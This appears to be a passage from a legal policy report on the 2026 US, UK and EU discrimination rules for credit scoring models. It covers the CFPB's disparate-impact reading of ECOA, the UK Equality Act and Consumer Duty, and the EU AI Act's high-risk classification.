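ECOA makes it unlawful to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The CFPB reads this simply as a ban on treating people differently. It relies mainly on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The majority wrote that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose.

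The Fair Housing Act includes wording about effects. Under the Act, no one may refuse to sell or rent a home, or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. Employment law has a similar phrase about practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker. ECOA has neither phrase. The CFPB also cited *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case about the age discrimination statute. The justices agreed that one clause, which bans discrimination without mentioning effects, covers only disparate treatment, though a plurality read the next clause more broadly.

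Opponents have a good answer in another part of *Inclusive Communities*, where the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act's section on lending, section 805(a), covers disparate impact even though it also lacks any words about effects. That section forbids discrimination "because of" race and other characteristics in making home loans available or in their terms, which is very close to ECOA's wording.

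The CFPB replies that ECOA has no counterpart to section 805(c), which allows property appraisers to consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. That permission would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, so the Supreme Court took it as a sign that Congress assumed liability for discriminatory effects. ECOA's exceptions instead permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a sound scoring system. CFPB lawyers conceded in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote section 805. They gave little weight to later congressional action on ECOA, including the rejection in 1995 and 1997 of bills that would have limited the statute to intentional discrimination.

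The opponents' other textual arguments are weaker. NCLC argues that *Griggs* interpreted the same words that ECOA uses, "on the basis of", but those words come from the justices' opinion, and the employment statute uses "because of". Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which implies that some violations are not. The CFPB answered that intent comes in degrees. It could have added that a lender can break ECOA's procedural rules by accident, for example by failing to send a notice, so the provision has a purpose even if the statute does not cover disparate impact.

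The rule's opponents have the stronger argument on the legislative history. The Senate report on the 1976 statute stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress re-enacted the entire statute that year, so the report is part of the history of the law now in force, although some supporters of the rule dismissed it because it came two years after Congress first wrote the ban. The CFPB's stronger objection is that Congress voted on the text, not the report, and that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability based on legislative history alone.

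Lower courts have mostly accepted the effects test without much analysis. In *Miller v. American Express* (1982), the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for a widow whose card American Express had cancelled automatically when her husband died, and held that she did not have to prove intent to discriminate. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 1987, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that the test applied without deciding the question. No appeals court had rejected the effects test when the CFPB did. By contrast, nine appeals courts had agreed that the Fair Housing Act allowed disparate impact claims before Congress amended it in 1988, and the Supreme Court gave weight to that agreement in 2015.

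The CFPB also argued from the statute's purpose. Like Trump, it worried that liability for unequal results pushes lenders to base decisions on race. It thought this might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but it reached no conclusion. Consumer groups replied that the CFPB had given no example of a lender basing decisions on race for this reason, and that credit differs from university admissions, where admitting one applicant means rejecting another.

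The worry is more plausible for some corrections than for others. A lender that adds points to every Black applicant's score plainly treats applicants differently by race. A lender that chooses whichever of two race-blind models has the smaller racial gap considers race in making the choice, but still applies the same calculation to every applicant. In its argument, the CFPB treats the two practices as much the same. How far a lender can go in closing a gap will depend on how courts distinguish them.

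A court need not defer to the CFPB's reading of ECOA, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. An applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the court to reject that reading. The present Supreme Court usually starts from a statute's text, which here favours the CFPB, but section 805(a) gives a lower court a respectable reason to disagree with the agency.

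### Two lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of fair housing groups, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington in May 2026. According to NCLC, the plaintiffs asked the court to cancel the rule on the grounds that it conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB did not follow proper procedure in making it. They allege that the cost-benefit analysis was poor, that the comment period of 32 days was too short, that the CFPB did not convene a required panel of small businesses, and that its acting director had no authority to serve in that role. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued.

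The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. NCLC, one of the organisations representing them, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that they challenge all three changes, on effects, discouragement and special purpose programmes. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have ruled, so the rule remains in force.

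The plaintiffs could win without a ruling on the main question, which is whether ECOA covers disparate impact. A judge who finds the cost-benefit analysis inadequate could cancel the rule on that ground alone, which would restore the old wording of Regulation B. The CFPB could then start a new rulemaking.

ECOA reduces the risk to lenders in the meantime by protecting those that act in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This defence may cover a lender that runs a neutral model with a large gap today, although a plaintiff could dispute what counts as conformity with a rule that merely doesn't forbid something. It would not cover use of the same model after a court had restored the effects test, so a lender building a model to use for several years has a reason to keep records of the alternatives it considered.

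The CFPB's revision of Regulation B also does not cover most car dealers, because Congress left the Federal Reserve in charge of ECOA rules for them.

### Mortgages and the Fair Housing Act

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans that use a home as collateral, such as second mortgages and home equity lines. Its protected characteristics are race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which mainly concerns households with children. It does not cover age, marital status or public assistance, so a retired person whom a mortgage model unintentionally disadvantages has no effects claim on those grounds under this statute, or under ECOA as the CFPB reads it.

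In *Inclusive Communities*, a case about how Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing, the Supreme Court accepted liability for disparate impact by 5 votes to 4, but limited it. A plaintiff has to identify a particular policy and show that it caused the disparity, and a statistical difference alone is not enough. An applicant challenging a mortgage model would probably have to point to the model, a variable in it or the cut-off, and show how it lowered approvals for her group.

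The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has had rules for disparate-impact cases since 2013. Like the old commentary to Regulation B, they shift the burden of proof between the two sides. On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed deleting them, arguing that they presume unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups and that courts should work out the test themselves (HUD, 2026). The claim about a presumption does not match Supreme Court precedent, which requires a plaintiff to first trace the difference to a policy.

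HUD's proposed repeal does not appear to be final, although some headlines have announced it as if it had already happened. *Reconstructing Opportunity* (8 December 2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance's list of priorities for the next Congress, still describes it as something HUD "has proposed". Even a final repeal would leave disparate impact liability in place, because that liability rests on a Supreme Court decision that HUD cannot overrule. Kelly's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises that housing providers must keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects whatever HUD does. A repeal would remove the common set of steps for deciding these claims, and courts in different parts of the country might then require different proof from plaintiffs.

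Enforcement has weakened more than the law has. The National Fair Housing Alliance reports that HUD has cut its fair housing enforcement staff in half. The Alliance opposes the administration and has sued the CFPB, but the reported cut is consistent with Trump's order that agencies give disparate impact low priority. A mortgage lender is now more likely to be challenged by a private applicant, a fair housing group or a state than by a federal agency.

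### State lending law

According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has at least one statute against credit discrimination, with five in New York, six in Massachusetts and seven in California. The CFPB's reading of ECOA does not bind state courts when they interpret these statutes. Some states also protect groups that ECOA leaves out.

The states differ in how clearly they cover unintended effects. New York has the clearest position of the states NCLC describes. Its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and other lenders in the state, reminded the industry in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under the state's fair lending law. New Jersey's civil rights division adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that extend to lending. Maryland amended its housing law in May 2026 to prohibit policies with a discriminatory effect, which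 helps mortgage applicants but probably not credit card applicants.

NCLC also lists California, Illinois and Massachusetts among the states with strong statutes, and the Massachusetts attorney general has used state law against a student lender's scoring model. But a strong statute does not always include an effects test for every product. The test comes from a regulation in some states and from court decisions in others, and it may apply to home loans but not to credit cards, so a lender has to check the rules for each product in each state.

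In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in lending, housing and employment (NFHA, 2026). They can act on it in their own courts whatever federal regulators do. One commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would barely change their compliance programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue over discriminatory effects. This is most likely to be true of a bank that runs one model nationwide, since a separate version for New York may cost more than meeting New York's standard everywhere. A lender that operates only in states without an effects test has gained more freedom.

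### Colorado's AI law and federal attempts to override the states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, including those used in lending, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the annual assessments.

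The remaining duties are procedural. A lender must tell consumers when it uses automated technology that materially influences a decision about them, and must keep records. The decisions covered include access to "a financial or lending service", according to *Colorado Enacts Replacement for Artificial Intelligence Law*, an alert from the trade association RMAI. The definition of the technology, as quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, is broad. It includes any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate scores that help someone reach a decision about an individual. An ordinary scorecard fits that description, so the Colorado rules apply whether or not logistic regression counts as AI, a question that troubles European lenders.

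The new law also drops the 2024 act's exemption for financial institutions that already faced similar obligations and supervision, according to Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A refused applicant therefore cannot sue under it, and a gap between groups does not in itself violate it. Anyone who wants to challenge such a gap has to rely on Colorado's ordinary discrimination statutes or on federal law.

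Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a pending court challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the start date.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked officials to draft legislation to override them. Like his order on disparate impact, this one cannot cancel a statute by itself. Until Congress overrides a particular state law, or a court strikes it down for conflicting with federal law or the Constitution, a lender that ignores it cannot rely on the order as a defence.

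Most state lending laws would also be hard to target in a campaign against AI rules, because they do not single out AI. ECOA leaves state credit discrimination laws in place unless they are inconsistent with it, and the CFPB may not treat a state law as inconsistent if it gives applicants greater protection. The CFPB therefore could not use its new reading of ECOA to displace New York's effects test. A law written for automated decisions, like Colorado's, is more vulnerable.

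### The rules by type of loan

The position in December 2026 depends on what the applicant wants to borrow for.

| Loan | Intentional discrimination, including deliberate proxies | Unintended effects under federal law | Unintended effects under state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Illegal under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act | Covered by the Fair Housing Act, but not for age, marital status or public assistance | Covered in some states, including Maryland |
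| Credit card | Illegal under ECOA | Not covered, on the CFPB's reading of ECOA, which the courts have yet to test | Covered in some states; New York's regulator has warned lenders |
| Small business loan | Illegal under ECOA | As for credit cards, unless the owner's home secures the loan, in which case the Fair Housing Act may apply | Depends on whether the state's statute includes business credit |

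## Which discrimination rules bind a lender in the United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 covers mortgages, credit cards and business loans in Great Britain, and a lender can break it unintentionally. Northern Ireland has its own equality statutes. A woman whose score falls because a model has linked her pharmacy and childcare spending to default would have an arguable claim in Britain, but none under the CFPB's new reading of US credit law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay and to monitor outcomes for different groups of customers.

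### What the Equality Act forbids

Section 29 of the Equality Act 2010 bars anyone who provides a service to the public from discriminating by refusing it or by offering it on worse terms. Credit is a service, so the ban covers interest rates and credit limits as well as refusals. For services, the protected characteristics are age (from 18), disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origin. Marital status is not on this list, though US credit law protects it.

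Section 13 of the Equality Act 2010 covers direct discrimination. In *Quinn v Williams Furniture* (1981), under an earlier statute, the Court of Appeal ruled against a shop that required a husband's guarantee before giving his wife credit, because it would not have asked the same of a man. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because pension age was an exact proxy for sex, and that a good motive was no defence. Except in the case of age, a lender cannot justify direct discrimination by showing that the characteristic predicts default.

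Section 19 deals with indirect discrimination, which has four elements:

1. The lender applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone, whatever their characteristics.
2. It puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with people who don't.
3. It puts the applicant at that disadvantage.
4. The lender cannot show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

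The Supreme Court said in *Homer* (2012) that "proportionate" means appropriate to the aim and reasonably necessary for it. Judges weigh this for themselves, rather than asking only whether a reasonable business might have done the same. The Court of Appeal held in *Heskett* (2020) that saving money is not enough on its own to justify a practice, though a business may count cost among its reasons.

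An applicant has to prove the first three elements, and the lender the fourth. Under section 136, once the applicant has proved enough for a court to conclude, absent another explanation, that the lender discriminated, the lender must prove that it did not. Under the American effects test, the applicant had to show that a less unequal model would serve the lender as well, whereas in Britain the lender has to show that its rule was reasonably necessary. That will usually mean explaining why a milder rule would not be enough.

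Disabled applicants have a further claim under section 15. Suppose a man ran up debts during a manic episode, missed payments on them, and now loses points on a lender's scorecard as a result. The lender has treated him unfavourably because of something that arose from his disability, and he does not need statistics about other disabled people to bring the claim. The lender can argue in its defence that the deduction is proportionate, or that it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have known. An automated lender that never asks about disability will often rely on the second defence.

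### Why a lender may use age

Age discrimination in services has been illegal since October 2012, but Schedule 3 of the Act exempts anything a business does in connection with a financial service, including credit. When a business considers a person's age in assessing risk, the exemption applies only if the business uses information that is relevant to the risk and comes from a source on which it is reasonable to rely.

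A British bank may therefore deduct points from a 70-year-old's score if sound data support the deduction, whereas an American bank may not count an older applicant's age against her even with such data. The exemption also removes most claims about variables that are only correlated with age, such as the length of a credit history. If a lender refuses a 19-year-old because of a short credit history, the applicant has no claim for age discrimination, although someone else with an equally short history may have a claim for race discrimination.

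### What the FCA adds

The FCA's Consumer Credit sourcebook (CONC) requires a lender to make a reasonable creditworthiness assessment before it grants regulated consumer credit. Mortgages have a separate sourcebook. The lender must consider both the risk that it will lose money and the risk that the customer will be unable to repay without borrowing more, missing other bills or suffering serious financial harm. An ordinary credit score mainly measures the lender's own risk, so a good score alone may not satisfy the rule. CONC sets no cut-off and gives nobody a right to a loan. It lets the lender gather information from the applicant where appropriate and from a credit bureau where necessary, so the lender can use payslips and bank statements when the bureau has little data on the applicant.

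The Consumer Duty is broader. According to the FCA's *Consumer Duty implementation* (2024), it came into force on 31 July 2023 for products on sale and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must also act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial goals. The law firm TLT reports that the FCA's example of the risks was AI in risk assessment, which may serve some customers well but shut others out of the market.

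Under the FCA's guidance on the Duty, a firm might not be acting in good faith if its AI embeds or amplifies bias that leads to worse outcomes for some groups, unless it can objectively justify the difference (FCA researchers, *Addressing Bias in Supervised Machine learning for Financial Services*, 2024). This test resembles section 19 of the Equality Act, but the Duty also protects groups the Act leaves out, such as people who have low incomes or are recently bereaved. The FCA must also read its rules alongside equality law (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

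To meet the Duty, a lender must monitor its customers' outcomes and check whether one group does worse than another. In July 2026, the FCA reviewed how firms do this, looking at their strategy, use of data and testing, and governance, according to CMS's *FCA Review*. Smaller firms may use a short set of indicators if they can show how they find and correct harm (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

The Duty contains no numerical test. A lender with an approval ratio of 0.67 does not breach it on that basis alone, and a lender with a ratio of 0.95 may still breach it if a careless rule causes the remaining gap. The Duty also does not require lenders to approve equal shares of each group, charge everyone the same price, or ask applicants their ethnicity. The FCA describes the Duty as outcomes-focused and not prescriptive, in a statement quoted by Mortgage Solutions (2026).

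That flexibility makes monitoring harder, because a bank that does not ask about ethnicity cannot compare outcomes by it. The rules also work better for existing borrowers than for refused applicants. The Consumer Duty covers prospective customers, but a lender that tracks only arrears and complaints among people it accepted will learn nothing about those it turned away.

### A scorecard that penalises short UK credit histories

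Suppose a nurse moved from India to Leeds eleven months ago. She has a steady salary and made her card payments on time in India for eight years, but British credit bureaus have no record of those payments. A lender's scorecard deducts 30 points from applicants whose oldest UK account is under two years old, and none from those whose oldest UK account is two to five years old. She scores 585 against a cut-off of 600, so she would have been approved without the deduction. The lender approves 66% of British applicants and 44% of applicants of other nationalities, a ratio of 0.67.

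Being a migrant is not a protected characteristic. In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), the Supreme Court held that employers who exploited two Nigerian workers because of their precarious immigration status had not discriminated by race, since many non-British people are not vulnerable in that way. The nurse therefore has to base her claim on nationality or national origin. In *Orphanos v Queen Mary College* (1985), a precedent close to her situation, the House of Lords found that a college had indirectly discriminated against a Cypriot student by charging more to students who had not lived in the European Community for three years.

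The deduction is unlikely to be direct discrimination. Young British people and Britons returning after years abroad also have short files, so a short file does not match nationality as exactly as pension age matched sex. The question is harder for a boosted model that combines file length, phone contract, type of address and spending so well that it separates British from foreign applicants almost perfectly. No court has decided how closely a statistical proxy must match a protected characteristic for its use to be direct discrimination.

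For indirect discrimination, the nurse can identify the 30-point deduction as the criterion. If the lender used an opaque model, she might have to challenge the whole model, and *Essop v Home Office* (2017) suggests that she could. Civil servants in that case had to pass a skills test for promotion. The pass rate of ethnic minority candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and nobody could explain why. The Supreme Court held that the candidates had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but not why it did. They could use statistics to show this. The reasoning suits a model whose developers cannot say why it refuses more people from one group, although the case was about employment.

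Whether the nurse can prove the disadvantage depends on whom the court compares. The gap is 22 percentage points across all applicants, but it could be smaller if the court counted only people with similar incomes and debts, as the lender may want. *Essop* supports comparing everyone to whom the rule applies, but no judge has decided whom to compare in a case about a credit model, and the Act sets no minimum gap. The lender could also defeat the claim by showing that it would have refused her anyway, for example because the loan was unaffordable.

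The lender would then have to justify the deduction. Avoiding loans that people cannot repay is a legitimate aim, and the FCA requires lenders to pursue it. The Act also exempts some residence rules that legislation requires, but CONC does not require a long UK credit history, so the lender would still have to show that the deduction is proportionate.

The lender's data might not support the full 30-point deduction. If the lender uses the scale from the earlier scorecard, on which 20 points double the odds of repayment, a 30-point deduction implies that the nurse's odds are about 2.8 times worse than those of someone with a longer file. But most short files in the training data may belong to young people with little experience of debt. Suppose that 4% of recent arrivals default, compared with 3% of otherwise similar borrowers with files of two to five years. Their odds of repayment are then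 24 to 1 and about 32 to 1, a difference worth roughly 9 points. With a 9-point deduction, the nurse would score 606 and get the loan.

The lender could reply that it has too few recent arrivals to estimate a separate figure, that foreign records are expensive to check, or that a separate scorecard for migrants would itself treat people differently by nationality. The last argument carries weight if the lender asks for nationality, but less if it lets anyone with a short credit file submit bank statements or an overseas credit report.

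*Naeem* (2017), which the Supreme Court decided together with *Essop*, could help the lender. The Prison Service paid chaplains by length of service and had employed only Christian chaplains on salaries until 2002, so Muslim chaplains earned less on average. The Court accepted that this put Muslims at a disadvantage, but left in place a tribunal's finding that the scheme was justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter pay scale. A credit history also takes time to build, and newcomers have not had that time. A lender that is testing overseas data and has set a date for using it would have a better case than one that has never looked for an alternative.

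| Step in the nurse's claim | Settled | Not yet decided for a credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply? | Yes, to the refusal and to the terms of a loan | |
| Which characteristic? | Nationality or national origin, not immigration status | |
| Direct or indirect? | An exact proxy is direct, whatever the motive | How close a model's proxy must come to count as exact |
| What is the criterion? | A single scorecard rule can qualify | Whether the whole of an opaque model qualifies |
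| Is there a disadvantage? | Statistics can prove it, without a reason for the gap | Which applicants to compare, and how large a gap is enough |
| Is the rule proportionate? | The lender must prove it | How much accuracy or money it must give up for a smaller gap |

Since January 2024, section 19A has also allowed some people who do not share the characteristic to bring the claim. A British man who has an equally short credit file after ten years in Canada could sue if the deduction puts non-British people at a disadvantage and puts him at substantively the same disadvantage.

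Under the Consumer Duty, the lender should notice that people with short credit files are getting poor outcomes and consider whether it can assess them in another way. The FCA could question a lender that never checked for this. *Look before you leap*, written for the CCTA, a trade body of consumer lenders, concedes that overly rigid AI criteria may exclude people who could manage credit, which would go against the Duty's purpose. But the Duty would not require the lender to accept the nurse.

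### UK policy at the end of 2026

The FCA has decided against rules specific to AI. FOW (2026) reported that Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy, restated its principles-based approach in June 2026 and promised examples of good and poor practice later in the year. The other UK rules that affect scoring models are also general. They include data protection law, with its safeguards for automated decisions, and the Bank of England's 2023 principles on managing model risk in banks.

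The main challenge to this approach came from the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The MPs accused the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers to serious harm. Their concerns included opaque credit decisions and the exclusion of disadvantaged customers. According to MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*, they asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026, rather than a new rulebook, on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who in a firm is responsible for harm.

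All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label in responses that the Treasury Committee published on 16 April (*AI in financial services*, 2026; Wiles, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). The Treasury replied that existing rules already oblige firms to manage the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply, and to the schemes in which firms can test AI. These answers establish that the rules cover AI, but they give a lender little help in deciding whether a particular gap is acceptable.

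In July the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by its executive director Sheldon Mills. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, report that Mills found the principles-based framework a credible foundation but thought supervisors could no longer look only at one firm at a time, because firms share AI suppliers. This matters in credit when several lenders license the same scoring model. The nurse could then be refused by all of them, while each lender's own monitoring showed a modest problem. Mills left the Consumer Duty unchanged, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes, and the FCA is to review which activities it regulates.

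The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. Its examples of good and poor practice come from supervision, talks with industry and the FCA's testing schemes. The guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). Latham expects supervisors to look harder at firms' use of AI and advises firms to compare their own systems with the examples. The examples are not new law. When the FCA issued similar examples on the Consumer Duty in March, it said those created no new requirements.

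The FCA's 2024 literature review gives a reason for its caution about fixed technical standards. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025), the review found that methods of correcting bias can reduce a model's accuracy, can have unintended effects on other groups, and need human review and attention to context. If the lender in the example deleted the file-length variable, its model might put more weight on time at the current address, which could hurt people who rent.

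### Existing law or specific rules

Responding to the Treasury Committee's report for the Personal Finance Society, a professional body for financial advisers, policy director Matthew Connell argues that good governance and processes can deal with the risks of AI without AI-specific regulation. Existing law has an advantage because a lender gains nothing under the Equality Act by changing its technology or arguing that its scorecard is not AI. A numerical limit might also encourage lenders to stop improving once they had met it.

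In 2023 the Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, called for public debate leading to agreed principles on which personal data firms may reasonably use to decide access and price, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reports. It also wanted firms to be more open about their use of data. It did not go as far as demanding legislation, but agreed principles would address a weakness in Connell's argument. A well-governed lender can document the 30-point deduction, test it and have a senior manager approve it, and still not know whether the law allows it. With a principle on short credit files, the lender would know before a refused applicant had to find the money and the evidence to sue.

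The Panel's proposal would work better for single variables than for a model that infers nationality from dozens of harmless ones. It would also need more than the FCA's support, because the FCA can decide what the Consumer Duty requires, but the courts decide what is proportionate under the Equality Act. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can issue statutory codes that courts must take into account where relevant. It has not written one on credit models, but such a code would give lenders firmer guidance on the Act than the FCA's examples can.

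## Which rules bind a lender in the European Union, and when a scoring system counts as high-risk

Two bodies of law apply to a lender in the European Union. Equality law and the new Consumer Credit Directive govern whom it may refuse and what terms it may offer, whatever technology it uses. The AI Act governs how companies build, document and use a high-risk scoring system, and those duties start on 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The AI Act applies directly in every member state. The equality and credit rules are directives, which each state has to write into its own law, so their details vary by country.

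### Race and sex

Directive 2000/43 forbids discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services offered to the public, and Directive 2004/113 forbids discrimination by sex. Both cover credit. Britain took its definition of indirect discrimination from EU directives, so the test and the shift in the burden of proof are much the same in British and EU law.

Unlike British law, the race directive does not cover nationality, a gap that matters to newcomers. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car buyer for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia, although he was a Danish citizen. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It held that country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin, and that the lender's rule disadvantaged everyone born outside the EU and its close trading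 partners, not one ethnic group. A nurse who moves from India to Munich and loses points for a short German credit file would face the same objection to a claim of ethnic discrimination, because Americans who move there and Germans returning from years abroad lose points too.

Using postcodes carries more legal risk. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, citing tampering, but within easy reach elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted because of the residents' ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma could also complain. A lender that marks down applicants from a neighbourhood because of its residents' ethnic origin is in a similar position.

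The leading case on sex discrimination concerns insurance. The 2004 directive banned different premiums for men and women but let member states permit them where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down that exception with effect from 21 December 2012 because it had no time limit and could therefore defeat the aim of equal treatment. Nothing in the directive allows lenders to price loans by sex on the basis of default statistics either. Even if the women in a bank's records repay more reliably than men with the same files, the bank may not treat women more favourably for that reason.

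In guidance to insurers after the ruling, the Commission accepted factors that merely correlate with sex if they were true risk factors in their own right. For example, it accepted engine size in motor insurance, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. By the same reasoning, a lender can use income, but it should be able to show that income predicts default among women and among men separately.

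### Traits that only national law protects

EU equality directives protect people from discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation at work, but not when they apply for a loan. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending this protection to services, but the member states must agree unanimously and have not done so. A 70-year-old who gets a lower credit score because of her age has therefore had to rely on national law, which differs from state to state.

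In 2018 Finland's discrimination tribunal ruled against Svea Ekonomi, a credit company that had refused a man credit for building materials he wanted to buy online. The company had scored him on statistics about people of his sex, age, first language and place of residence, without considering his own income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. EU equality law would have covered only the use of sex, and the claim about language rested on Finnish law.

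### What the Consumer Credit Directive adds

Directive 2023/2225 narrows this gap for consumer loans. Under Article 6, the conditions for getting credit may not discriminate against people legally resident in the EU by nationality, place of residence, or any ground in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include race, sex, age, disability, religion, sexual orientation, language, social origin and property. The nurse in Munich has a better claim under this directive than under the race directive because Article 6 covers nationality.

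The protection covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages, which fall under a 2014 directive that has no equivalent article. Lenders may also offer different conditions where "objective criteria" duly justify them. The Court of Justice has yet to interpret that phrase in this directive. A bank could argue that a variable's power to predict default is an objective criterion. That reading would remove most of the ban on age discrimination wherever age predicts default. An applicant would answer that the equality directives require a rule to be necessary as well as objective. The second reading fits better with the reference to the Charter, but a lender that follows it may give up accuracy that a court later decides it could have kept.

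Article 18 requires a lender to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to use only as much as the size and risk of the loan warrant. The lender may not use social networks as a source, or use what data protection law calls special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The ban on special categories does not cover sex or age. It applies to the assessment itself, and the AI Act has separate rules on using sensitive data to test a model for bias.

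It is less clear how far the ban extends to proxies. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data. A card issuer whose boosted model learns from pharmacy spending in applicants' bank transactions may therefore be using prohibited data, even though no field in its database is labelled "health". A postcode is not sensitive data in this sense, but it is hard to call it a fact about an applicant's finances.

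The directive also protects people who have had cancer when they buy insurance linked to a loan. Each member state must set a period, no longer than 15 years from the end of treatment, after which insurers may no longer use the diagnosis, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*.

### How far the member states have got

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required member states to pass laws implementing the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports that the Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 states for failing to report that they had fully adopted the directive. Its list includes every state except Denmark, Hungary, Italy and Slovakia.

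Some of the 23 states were further behind than others. France received a notice, yet Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* records that it completed the work on 3 September 2025. Malta's financial regulator announced changes to its rulebook on the day of the deadline, with separate rules for banks and other lenders, according to Chambers' *Malta's Transposition of the Consumer Credit Directive II*. Ireland had not published its law when A&L Goodbody, an Irish law firm, wrote its guide to the directive, though the finance department had decided to use seven of the 23 options it leaves to each state. The notices indicate which states were late in 2025, but some may have finished before the rules took effect.

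The delay matters to applicants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private bank. In a state without a new law, a refused applicant cannot sue the bank under Article 6. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state. Bandini (2023) explains in *European Union* that credit agreements signed before 20 November 2026 generally stay under the 2008 directive.

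### Four questions about a scoring system

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers AI systems meant to judge the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) or give them a credit score. Whether a lender's system is high-risk depends on four questions, taken in order.

1. Is it an AI system? If not, the Act's high-risk rules do not apply.
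2. Is it meant for evaluating people's creditworthiness or for giving them a credit score? If not, point 5(b) does not apply.
3. Is its main purpose to detect financial fraud? If so, it is not high-risk.
4. Does it perform only a minor task of the kinds listed in Article 6(3), without profiling anyone? If so, the company that built it can exempt it.

The European Commission has explained how it would answer the last three in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Even final guidelines would not bind anyone, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects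 national authorities to follow them.

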